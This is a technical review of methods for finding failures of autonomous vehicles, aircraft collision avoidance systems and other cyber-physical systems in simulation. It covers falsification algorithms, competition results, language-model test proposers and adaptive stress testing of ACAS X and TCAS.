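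Five years later, in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small model car on indoor tracks to look for the source of such disagreements. They tested two driving systems. The modular system locates obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a route around them. The end-to-end system is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. Besides full simulation and real driving, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real car drove while its software received only simulated sensor data. In the other, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects inserted. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

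| Test | Real driving | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, real sensors with virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

Full simulation was wrong in both directions. To find out why it missed the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures had come from perception, which the simulated sensor made too easy. The simulated car also travelled 30 percent too far at a given throttle setting, but this mattered less on this course. The samples are small and come from a toy-sized car, and the gap between simulation and reality may be quite different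 for a full-size vehicle. Still, the results show that a simulator can miss a failure that occurs in half of real runs.

Few studies directly check whether simulated and real tests agree on safety outcomes. Of the 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality that Lambertenghi and colleagues catalogued in 2026, 107 compared sensor data or perception and 96 compared driving behavior, such as speed or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. A simulator can produce realistic images and still be wrong about whether the system fails, so testers cannot learn from most of this literature how far to trust a search that finds no failures.

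### Two crashes and the assumptions that would have hidden them

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road.

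A search would have missed this event if its scenarios placed pedestrians only at crosswalks. It would also have missed the software's error if the simulator gave the planner each object's true type and position, as in the model-car experiment, because the classification would never have changed. The Board's findings show that these assumptions could hide such a crash, but not that Uber's own simulations used them.

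In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report, filed with US regulators the following month, the software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

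The first impact depends on a rare chain of events, and a disturbance model fitted to ordinary traffic might give that chain almost no probability. Even a search that found the impact could miss the dragging. In Lee and colleagues' method, for example, a run ends as soon as a failure occurs, and many tests of driving systems count any collision as the failure. To find the dragging, a search would need a simulator that keeps running after the impact and models what the car's sensors register with a person underneath it.

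## Searching for any failure by optimization

Let x be the list of numbers that the search may set and r(x) the robustness of the run that x produces. To push r(x) below zero within its simulation budget, the search repeats four steps:

1. Choose an x within the allowed ranges.
2. Turn x into input signals and run the simulator.
3. Compute r(x).
4. If r(x) is negative, stop and report x as a counterexample. Otherwise record x and r(x) and return to step 1.

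The methods differ mainly in step 1. None of them needs to find the lowest possible score, because any negative score is enough. But *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) points out that nobody knows in advance whether the lowest score is negative, so there may be nothing to find.

With a black box, the search has no formula for r(x), so it cannot calculate which change to x would lower the score. It has to infer a direction from earlier runs, which can be uninformative. Ramezani mapped the score for a simulated car whose cruise control must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Ramezani ran all 400 combinations on a grid of two inputs, the lead car's acceleration at the start and its braking after 7.5 seconds. Where the lead car accelerated hard and then braked gently, every run had the same score, so a search starting in that region could not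 infer a direction. The scores were the same because the cars were closest at the very start, before the inputs had any effect.

### Random draws and corners

Uniform random testing draws each number uniformly from its range, without using the scores. It is the natural baseline and works well when counterexamples occupy a sizable fraction of the box. For example, random testing took about eight runs on average to violate AT2, which limits the transmission model's engine speed to 4,750 for 10 seconds.

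Many systems fail at extreme inputs, so another simple method is to try the corners of the box, where every number is at its minimum or maximum. For AT1, the speed limit of 120 for 20 seconds, the input has ten numbers, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. At a corner, a violation requires four throttle values at the maximum and two brake values at zero, so one corner in 2⁶ = 64 is a counterexample, compared with about one in 64 million uniform random draws by the earlier estimate.

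The number of corners doubles with each added input value, so a benchmark with 40 values has about a trillion. Testing only corners also misses failures that need moderate inputs, such as the violation of the first-gear requirement caused by throttle settings near 35, 0 and 50 percent. Ramezani combined corners with random draws and found that this method did best on some easy problems, ahead of real optimizers.

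### Learning from the scores

Simulated annealing starts from one input and repeatedly proposes a random change. It accepts any change that lowers the score, and accepts one that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ). With β = 0.1, a rise of 10 has a 37 percent chance of acceptance and a rise of 50 has less than 1 percent. Accepting some worse inputs lets the search escape from a local minimum, where every small change raises the score. Raising β over time makes the search accept worse inputs less often, so it settles near a minimum. The method suits fast simulators because it needs almost no computing besides the simulations.

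The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by score, moves the center toward the best ones and stretches the distribution in the directions that improved the score. If several throttle values have to rise together, the distribution lengthens along that diagonal. The cross-entropy method for estimating failure probabilities adjusts its distribution in a similar way. Each batch requires many runs, so CMA-ES also suits fast simulators.

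When each run is slow, Bayesian optimization spends more effort on choosing it. The method fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the runs so far. For any untried input, the model gives a predicted score m and a standard deviation s, which is larger far from the inputs already tried. A common rule is to choose the input with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, b:

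(b − m)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (b − m)/s

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. Suppose the best score so far is 5. At input A the model predicts 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and at input B it predicts 8 with a standard deviation of 6. The expected improvements are 1.00 and 1.19, so the rule selects B by a small margin. For falsification, B is a much better choice than A, because the chance of a negative score is about 9 percent at B and practically zero at A. Ramezani's version of Bayesian optimization therefore uses a rule designed to find violations rather than the lowest score.

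Ramezani writes that standard Bayesian optimization scales poorly when the input has more than about 15 numbers, because covering the search space takes too many runs and updating the model takes a lot of computation. One remedy, TuRBO, fits the model only in a small region around the best input so far. It doubles the region's size after several improvements in a row, halves it after several runs in a row without improvement, and starts again elsewhere when the region becomes too small.

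Like ARIsTEO, other tools for slow simulators search a surrogate and refine it as they go. FlexiFal's surrogate is a decision tree that predicts robustness from the inputs. Each branch of the tree corresponds to a set of input ranges, so FlexiFal draws new tests from the ranges where predicted robustness is negative. If the tests produce no violation, it adds data and fits the tree again. FReaK approximates the system with a linear model, which is simple enough for a solver to compute the input with the lowest predicted robustness. It can start after a single random run.

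### Building an input step by step

All of these methods choose a complete input before the run begins. Tree and path-planning methods build the input piece by piece and can reuse the early part of a promising run. The best-known planner, the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has already reached, and tries disturbances that lead from there toward the target. It adds the resulting state to the tree and picks a new target. Corso and colleagues describe a variant that starts from a failure and grows the tree backward in time, which helped find rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system.

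These methods suit systems in which the hard part is reaching an unusual state, but they need a simulator that can restart from a saved state or replay a run exactly. The driving software that Fremont and colleagues tested took a slightly different path each time, which would make replay unreliable. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) uses planners such as RRT to search over partial simulations. On an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural network controller, this method outperformed the alternatives they tried.

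Las Vegas tree search tries long, extreme disturbances first and moves to shorter, milder ones only as needed. It should do well on failures like the one in AT1, which needs full throttle for 20 seconds. Monte Carlo tree search can also work with a numerical optimizer. The tree chooses a range for each disturbance, and the optimizer chooses values within those ranges. Simulated annealing gains more from this combination than CMA-ES, which already explores widely by itself.

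Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function that gives the next disturbance for the current state. A policy does not have to store a whole sequence of disturbances, so it can handle long runs, and it also handles randomness in the simulator. Corso and colleagues warn that training can be brittle and take many runs. CRLFal, which rewards the learner at every step, did better than that warning suggests. It was tested on 16 requirements for the transmission and for a line of five cars, with ten attempts per requirement and only 100 runs per attempt. It found a violation in all ten attempts for 15 of the requirements and in eight for the other.

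### The yearly competition

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP compares these methods on shared models. Each team runs its tool ten times on each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run, and submits the inputs it finds. Khandait and colleagues then replay the inputs for the models their checker supports. Teams use their own computers, so the competition compares numbers of simulations, not running times.

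The table gives the 2026 results for AT1, with the average number of simulations in successful attempts in parentheses.

| Tool | How it chooses tests | Arbitrary inputs | Fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | random draws | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ARIsTEO | refined surrogate | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing, partly hand-written score | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimization | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 (1,132) |
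| ForeSee | tree search with CMA-ES | 8 of 10 (473) | 8 of 10 (473) |
| FalCAuN | learned automaton | 10 of 10 (448) | not run |
| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 (31) | 10 of 10 (31) |
| GLLMPro | language model | not run | 10 of 10 (1) |

Full throttle throughout with no braking is an obvious counterexample to AT1, yet four of the seven methods tested with arbitrary inputs never found any counterexample. ATheNA's failure is the most surprising, because its hand-written score for AT1 rewards a high minimum throttle and low braking, which nearly describes that input. Simulated annealing probably still had trouble moving six numbers close to their limits at once. FalCAuN had an easier task, because its setup allowed only throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325.

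Two entries in the table need careful interpretation. CRLFal ran only with fixed steps, and the report copies those figures into the results for arbitrary inputs. Its counterexamples are valid there too, because the rules for arbitrary inputs allow steps, but CRLFal did not search the same set of inputs as the other tools. The ConBO-LS entry covers only one of the optimizers in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox. ConBO-LS had 1,500 simulations for all ten transmission requirements combined, whereas Part-X, another optimizer in the toolbox, found a violation of AT1 in all ten attempts, using about 35 simulations on average.

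The averages can also mislead, because they leave out failed attempts. One requirement concerns a neural network that positions a levitating magnet. With arbitrary inputs, random testing succeeded in all ten attempts and ARIsTEO in only three. ARIsTEO's average was still lower, at 25 simulations compared with 39, but it covers only those three attempts. Ten attempts are also a small sample. A method that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6 percent chance of failing ten times in a row.

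### Language models as proposers

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published LLM-Falsifier, in which a language model performs step 1 of the loop. The prompt contains the signal information described earlier, the requirement, the input ranges, and the last ten tests with their scores. The model returns one new list of numbers. The main experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and allowed 100 simulations per attempt, compared with 1,500 for the competition tools.

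Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier with the tools in the previous year's contest, using the results in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). They ranked the tools by number of successes, then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. On six, including AT1, it found a counterexample in the first simulation of every attempt. A numerical optimizer has no scores to learn from before its first simulation, so it could do that only by luck or with a well-chosen starting point.

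On ten of those 14 requirements, uniform random testing also succeeded in every attempt but needed more simulations than the language model. The language model's clearest gains were on the other four: AT1, one magnet requirement, one requirement for the line of cars, and the F-16 requirement. Random testing succeeded in seven of ten attempts on the line of cars and in none on the other three.

LLM-Falsifier never succeeded on the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, a harder version of the magnet requirement, or a steam condenser. Its smaller budget may explain some of these results, but not its result on the standard magnet requirement, where it succeeded in one of ten attempts. Random testing needed 39 simulations on average for that requirement. If each random run has the same chance of success, 100 runs would include at least one success about 93 percent of the time.

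#### What the names give away

To find out which parts of the prompt helped the model, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed some of them and tested a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. When the inputs were identified only by number and the scores were the only feedback, it found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten attempts, after 25 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the signal names and the requirement, it found a violation in every attempt, after 1.4 simulations on average. Words such as "throttle", "brake" and "speed" indicate which way to move each input before the first run.

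A tester can legitimately use this advantage, since real systems have named signals too. ATheNA's hand-written scores supply similar knowledge, though an engineer has to spend time writing them. But intuition can also mislead. On CC5, a requirement for the line of cars, adding the names and the formula cut the smaller model's successes from ten to five and raised the average number of simulations from 12 to 59. Names will also probably help most with failures that people would expect, while a designer usually wants to find the unexpected ones.

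The names don't explain every quick success, because the smaller model violated one magnet requirement with its first simulation even when the inputs had numbers instead of names. The input values allowed for that requirement run from 1.95 to 2.05, so an obvious first guess, such as 2 throughout, may have been enough.

Familiarity with the benchmarks could also help the language models. The transmission benchmark is more than a decade old, reports on the competition go back to 2017, and its models and results are public, so the training data may have included them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Their experiment with the prompt cannot settle it, because the word "throttle" could prompt either physical reasoning or recall of a published solution. They also examined the written reasoning of another model, gpt-oss-20b, which inferred high speed from high throttle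 and low braking. But full throttle is such an obvious answer that the model could have reached it by reasoning or by recall. The failures on the gear requirements suggest at least that the models were not simply repeating published counterexamples.

A fairer test would use new systems, or the old ones with the signal names swapped. The competition also has five benchmarks generated by a program, whose outputs have names like b1 and b2, but LLM-Falsifier's evaluation did not include them.

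GLLMPro, a new entrant in 2026, uses the larger model gpt-5 to propose up to eight inputs at a time. A filter discards invalid and repeated proposals before simulation. GLLMPro kept the original signal names, so its immediate success on AT1 may again reflect the model's familiarity with the benchmark.

Language models are slow and expensive compared with other optimizers. On the transmission model, each round of LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds with gpt-5-mini, so an unsuccessful attempt of 100 rounds would take more than two hours. This delay matters little if one simulation takes an hour, but a simulator that takes one second per run could complete thousands of random runs in those two hours.

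### Why one method is not enough

The 2026 results with fixed steps show how much the ranking changes between requirements. The table gives successes out of ten, with the average number of simulations in parentheses.

| Requirement | Uniform random | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT5, fourth gear | 10 (48) | 10 (40) | 10 (37) | 10 (161) |
| Five cars, CC2 | 10 (12) | 0 | 10 (15) | 10 (1) |
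| Five cars, CC5 | 10 (37) | 10 (52) | 10 (32) | 7 (251) |
| Pacemaker | 6 (576) | 0 | 10 (201) | 10 (5) |
| Magnet, harder version | 4 (358) | 5 (809) | 0 | 10 (170) |

ForeSee was one of the few tools to find a violation of AT1, but it never found one of CC2, for which random testing needed only 12 runs on average. GLLMPro was the best of the four on three requirements and the worst on the other two. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner, and Ramezani likewise found that the best method depends on the system and the requirement. A tester cannot tell in advance which method will suit a black-box system.

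A practical approach is to divide the available runs among methods with different weaknesses, including random draws and tests at the corners of the box. Reserving 500 of 1,500 runs for random draws gives a 99 percent chance of hitting any set of failures that fills 1 percent of the box. The random runs also provide a baseline for judging the other methods. If random testing finds a failure in ten runs, finding the same failure with an elaborate method is little evidence that the method is useful.

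Several methods can all miss the same failure. In 2026, random testing, ARIsTEO, FalCAuN, ForeSee and ConBO-LS failed in every attempt to find a violation of the steam condenser's requirement with arbitrary inputs. But FReaK had found one in all ten of its attempts the year before, after about 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so anyone who saw only that year's results could have concluded that the condenser was safe.

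## Adaptive stress testing: finding the most likely failure

Almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough, so adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the failure that is most likely under the disturbance model. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and used it to test prototypes of ACAS X. Researchers have since applied it to cars, drones, ships and flight planning software.

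### The objective and the reward

Let x₀, x₁, … be the disturbances at successive time steps, and let p(xₜ) be the likelihood that the disturbance model gives to each one, which may depend on the state of the simulation at that moment. AST tries to solve this problem:

maximize p(x₀) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …, subject to the run ending in a failure

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which path ranks highest. In the toy flight, where each second has a gust with probability 0.1, every gust adds −2.30 and every calm second adds −0.11. System A's most likely failure, five gusts followed by fifteen calm seconds, has a sum of −13.1. A flight without gusts has a higher sum, −2.1, but it doesn't end in a failure.

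A sum suits reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent chooses actions step by step and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward. In AST the actions are disturbances. Lee and colleagues build the reward from three parts:

- Each step before the end earns the log likelihood of its disturbance.
- A run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus, which may be zero.
- A run that ends without a failure earns minus its miss distance, a number that measures how close it came to failing.

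For two aircraft, the miss distance is the distance between them at their closest approach. Like robustness, it guides the search before any failure has been found. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards.

### Balancing failure against likelihood

The bonus and the miss distance together must outweigh the likelihood term, or the search will rank safe paths above failures. The table compares a failure that needs improbable disturbances with an uneventful safe path.

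| | Failing path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log likelihoods | −60 | −5 |
| Miss distance | none | 40 |
| Return with a bonus of 0 | −60 | −45 |
| Return with a bonus of 100 | 40 | −45 |

With no bonus, the safe path has the higher return, so the agent learns to prefer it. A bonus of 100 gives the failure path the higher return, as would any bonus above 15. In general, the failure path has the higher return when the bonus plus the safe path's miss distance exceeds the gap between the two log likelihoods. The tester doesn't know beforehand how improbable the most likely failure is, which is a reason to set the bonus high.

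The reward adds a distance to a log likelihood, so it has the same scale problem as robustness scores. If the miss distance of 40 is in feet, converting it to meters makes it about 12. The safe path's return then rises to −17, and the bonus has to exceed 43.

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that the bonus is generally 0. That is probably harmless for aircraft encounters measured in feet, because two aircraft that avoid an NMAC are always at least 100 feet apart, so every safe path loses at least 100. The NMAC with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ has a log likelihood of about −40, so a safe path would need a log likelihood above +60 to outrank it. Early in a search, miss distance matters far more than likelihood. When Lee and colleagues compared tree search with direct Monte Carlo, the best paths had an average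 return well below −1,000, mostly because many encounters ended with the aircraft far apart.

Other versions keep the bonus at 0 and subtract a large constant from every safe path, which produces the same ranking as a large bonus. In Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, a run without a collision loses 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) also uses very large penalties, so that the search finds a failure before it starts to improve the likelihood. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) makes the penalty infinite and drops the miss distance, for cases where nobody can define a useful one. (Its printed formula has a minus sign before the log likelihood, which would reward improbable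 disturbances. The sign should be positive.)

A huge penalty also causes a problem when the agent chooses disturbances partly at random. If one run in a hundred misses the failure and receives a penalty of 10,000, the average penalty is 100 per run, which is equivalent to a drop of 100 in log likelihood. Training may then mostly teach the agent to reach the failure reliably and do little to make that failure more likely.

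The standard reward gives every failure the same bonus, regardless of severity. Moss and colleagues wanted to find severe failures as well as likely ones in the part of a commercial flight management system that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. They looked for inconsistencies in the path's length. For failing runs, they subtracted the miss distance from the log likelihood and multiplied the result by 100. Multiplying makes a negative result much worse, so this reward favors failures only if the miss distance in a failure is negative enough to make the result positive. Their search found more failures, and more likely ones, than direct Monte Carlo or the cross-entropy method.

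### Tree search over random seeds

The search cannot access the ACAS X software's internal state, so it cannot save that state partway through an encounter and return to it later. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A formula generates these numbers from an integer called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The search picks one seed for each second of the encounter, and the simulator uses it to draw the pilots' commands from the disturbance model. The search can then return to an earlier point by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led to it.

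The search needs only three outputs from each step: the likelihood of the disturbances, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. It stores the seed sequences it has explored as a tree, in which each branch is one more second with a particular seed. One iteration of this Monte Carlo tree search goes as follows:

1. Reset the simulator to the starting positions.
2. Choose a seed. After N visits to a point in the tree, the search allows about 0.5 × N^0.85 different seeds there. If it has tried fewer, it draws a new one at random. Otherwise it reuses the seed with the highest value of Q + 100√(ln N / n), where n is the number of runs that used the seed at this point and Q is the average reward they collected from there on.
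3. Simulate one second with that seed. Repeat step 2 until the sequence of seeds is one that the tree does not yet contain, and add it.
4. Finish the run with random seeds.
5. Add up the rewards and update Q and n for every seed used inside the tree. If the return is the highest so far, save the whole sequence.

The square root in step 2 raises the value of seeds with few visits. Suppose the search has visited a point 100 times. One seed has an average of −500 over 40 runs and another has −550 over 5 runs. Their values are −466 and −454, so the search tries the second seed again, in case its poor average was bad luck.

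After 2,000 iterations, the formula allows about 320 seeds for the first second of the encounter, an average of roughly six runs per seed. The search returns to good seeds more often than that, but it can examine only a few closely. The variant of tree search that Lee and colleagues adapted approaches the best possible path as the number of iterations grows without limit, but it isn't guaranteed to find that path in 2,000.

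Consecutive seeds, such as 17 and 18, produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot make a promising turn slightly tighter and can only draw another seed. One seed also fixes the disturbances of every aircraft in that second, so the search cannot keep one pilot's command while changing another's. But every draw comes from the disturbance model, so the search rarely simulates wildly improbable commands.

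The method works only if the seeds control all the randomness, so it would not suit the driving software that Fremont and colleagues tested, which behaved differently in identical runs.

### Neural networks in place of the tree

Koren and colleagues replaced the tree with a neural network. At each step, the network receives the state of the simulation and outputs the center of a bell-shaped distribution. The search draws the next disturbance from that distribution. Training adjusts the network toward disturbances that led to higher returns. Unlike a search over seeds, the network can change one acceleration slightly without changing the others.

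They compared the two methods on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk, in three scenarios that differed in the number and position of pedestrians. The table lists the simulator steps each method needed and the reward of the collision it found.

| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, network | Reward, tree search | Reward, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
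| One pedestrian, farther back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that the network needs less than 1 percent of the steps that tree search needs. This is true in two of the three scenarios, but in the one with a single pedestrian farther back, the figure is 43 percent. They also multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, tree search reached a collision in the 43 percent scenario after about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the network used. The network still needed fewer steps in the other two scenarios, by factors of about 6 and 16.

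The rewards are harder to interpret because Koren and colleagues replaced the log likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M is the distance of a disturbance from its expected value, in standard deviations. Under their Gaussian disturbance model, the log likelihood falls by M²/2. The two measures can rank paths in opposite orders. Under the replacement, one disturbance of 10 standard deviations has a penalty of 2.4 and ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation have a total penalty of 6.9, so the search favors the single extreme disturbance. Under the actual model the penalties are 50 and 5, so the ten mild disturbances are vastly more likely.

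The replacement also penalizes small sensor errors much more heavily than the model does. Tree search left small errors in every step, and Koren and colleagues attribute much of its lower reward to them. When they recomputed its rewards with the errors set to zero, the gap narrowed but remained. In the scenario with one pedestrian near the road, tree search's reward rose from −131 to −71, compared with −62 for the network. The network's paths may well be more likely, but these rewards do not establish that.

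A network that takes the simulator's state as input cannot be used when that state is hidden. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) instead use a recurrent network, which stores information about earlier observations and actions and can partly infer the hidden state. Their agent steers several ships at once to cause a collision with a ship that has a collision avoidance system. An earlier version controlled one ship and produced only near-collisions.

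Sitorus and colleagues let the agent set waypoints for the ships instead of controlling their accelerations moment by moment, because ships under constant control tended to chase the target unrealistically. The reward also discourages abrupt turns. The trained network still worked after they replaced the collision avoidance system with another version. Testers have to restart a tree of seeds for each new encounter, so a reusable network could greatly reduce computing when software changes often.

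Some work called adaptive stress testing leaves out likelihood. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei reward their agents only for bringing aircraft close together. They tested a neural network that keeps aircraft apart by issuing speed advisories, in simulations of 30 aircraft. When the search controlled one aircraft, an average of 2.02 aircraft per simulation came into conflict, compared with 1.20 when that aircraft changed speed at random. With five controlled aircraft, the averages were 5.30 and 5.20, so learning added almost nothing. Without a likelihood term, this method is falsification, and its results do not indicate which conflicts to expect in real traffic.

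### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues started the 100 two-aircraft encounters from positions that were likely to lead to an NMAC. The search found 18 NMACs, and direct Monte Carlo found none. The simulated pilots followed their own plans until 5 seconds after their first advisory, when they began to obey it. They took 3 seconds to respond to any later change in the advisory.

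Lee and colleagues also tested encounters of three aircraft, which started on a circle, equally spaced and flying toward its center. With 1,000 iterations each, 25 of 100 encounters ended in an NMAC. The rise from 18 to 25 does not measure the added danger of a third aircraft, because the starting positions came from a different model and the search had half as many iterations. They sorted the failures by hand. Four examples show the range:

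| Encounter | Aircraft | Time of NMAC | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft swap altitudes during the pilot's delay | 2 | 36 s | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One turns fast while the other descends fast | 2 | 48 s | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| One is caught between aircraft above and below | 3 | 39 s | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| All three receive conflicting messages | 3 | 38 s | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the altitude-swap encounter, the software advised one pilot to climb while that aircraft was still above the other. The two crossed in altitude during the 5-second delay, so the pilot began the climb from below, toward the other aircraft. The software reversed its advice, but the correction came too late because of the 3-second delay. The two aircraft had also turned toward each other, which left less time. Lee and colleagues found that most NMACs, like this one, had several causes.

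In other cases the pilot maneuvered hard against an advisory before obeying it, or accelerated toward the other aircraft just as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such sudden maneuvers are even rarer than the encounter model implies. Real pilots get a traffic alert well before the first advisory, so they are less likely to blunder into another aircraft, but the simulator leaves out this effect. The search correctly maximized likelihood under the model, but the model makes these maneuvers too likely. A designer could guard against them by making the software intervene earlier, but it would then interrupt many more harmless flights.

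The conflicting messages point to a design fault. When a collision avoidance system issues an advisory, it broadcasts a message so that the other aircraft's system does not choose the same vertical direction. These messages coordinate one pair of aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, A may be assigned to climb and B to descend in the first pair, B to climb and C to descend in the second, and C to climb and A to descend in the third. Each aircraft then has one instruction to climb and one to descend.

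Usually only one aircraft gets conflicting messages. It flies level, and the other two climb or descend around it. In the encounters the search found, all three aircraft got conflicting messages, and the software advised all three pilots to hold the same vertical rate. The aircraft kept closing horizontally without gaining vertical separation.

The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. The result is therefore good evidence that a black-box search can find a real design fault without information about the software's internal logic, but weaker evidence that it finds faults experts have missed.

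### Testing ACAS X against TCAS

A failure of a new system matters more if the old system would have avoided it. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, describes a search that runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. The two encounters are identical until the systems issue different advisories, after which the aircraft may move differently.

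As before, the return includes a bonus if the system under test fails, or minus the miss distance if it doesn't. The same terms for the baseline have the opposite sign, so the return is higher when the baseline keeps the aircraft apart. The log likelihoods of both paths are added to the return. For the ACAS X tests, Lee and colleagues added a strong penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against an advisory, because the developers already knew about those failures and wanted to see others.

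This reward needs a larger failure bonus than the ordinary reward does. Suppose that in one pair of runs the aircraft miss by 200 feet with the system under test and by 1,500 feet with the baseline. Ignoring likelihood, the return is 1,300. In another pair, the system under test fails and the baseline misses by 700 feet, so the return is 700 plus the bonus. The pair with the failure has the higher return only if the bonus exceeds 600.

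Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, with 3,000 iterations and about three hours of computing for each. They kept the ten best paths from every search. Lee and colleagues later reported the reverse test as well:

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS succeeds | TCAS fails, ACAS X succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
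| Paths with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting encounters they came from | 10 | 22 |

They found it reassuring that TCAS had 39 percent more failing paths, which agreed with earlier random simulations. But paths from the same starting encounter are often nearly identical, so the last row is the better comparison. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. The random simulations of 75 million encounters are much stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer. Differential testing is more useful for showing where each system is weaker.

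ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary advisories. In one set of about 293,000 simulated encounters, it alerted 52 percent fewer aircraft than TCAS. The search found encounters where alerting later was harmful. In one, both aircraft were moving vertically toward each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised them to level off, but they could not do so in time and crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which now brought them together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely.

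TCAS failed differently, in an encounter where two aircraft approached head-on at nearly the same altitude. It issued its advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying brought them closer together. TCAS reversed the advice, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, so the reversed advice was wrong too. An NMAC occurred as they crossed a third time. ACAS X issued its advice slightly earlier and did not reverse it. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain the difference. Both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitude reports in steps of 25 feet, but ACAS X uses a more accurate method.

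### Small drones and the adoption of ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration also developed ACAS sXu, a version for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. A neural network trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, performed significantly better than tree search.

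Another advantage, according to Lipkis and colleagues, is that the method does not rely on expert advice. Random testing often finds rare failures only if someone who knows the system sets up the dangerous situations. Independent testers are supposed to find problems that nobody foresaw, which they are less likely to do if the system's designers tell them where to look.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, report that their trained agent caused a failure of ACAS sXu in 97 percent of runs. The agent controlled the aircraft's turns, climbs and forward acceleration, and the simulated pilots followed advisories after one second. Like the 18 percent for ACAS X, this figure measures how well the search finds failures, not the risk of collision.

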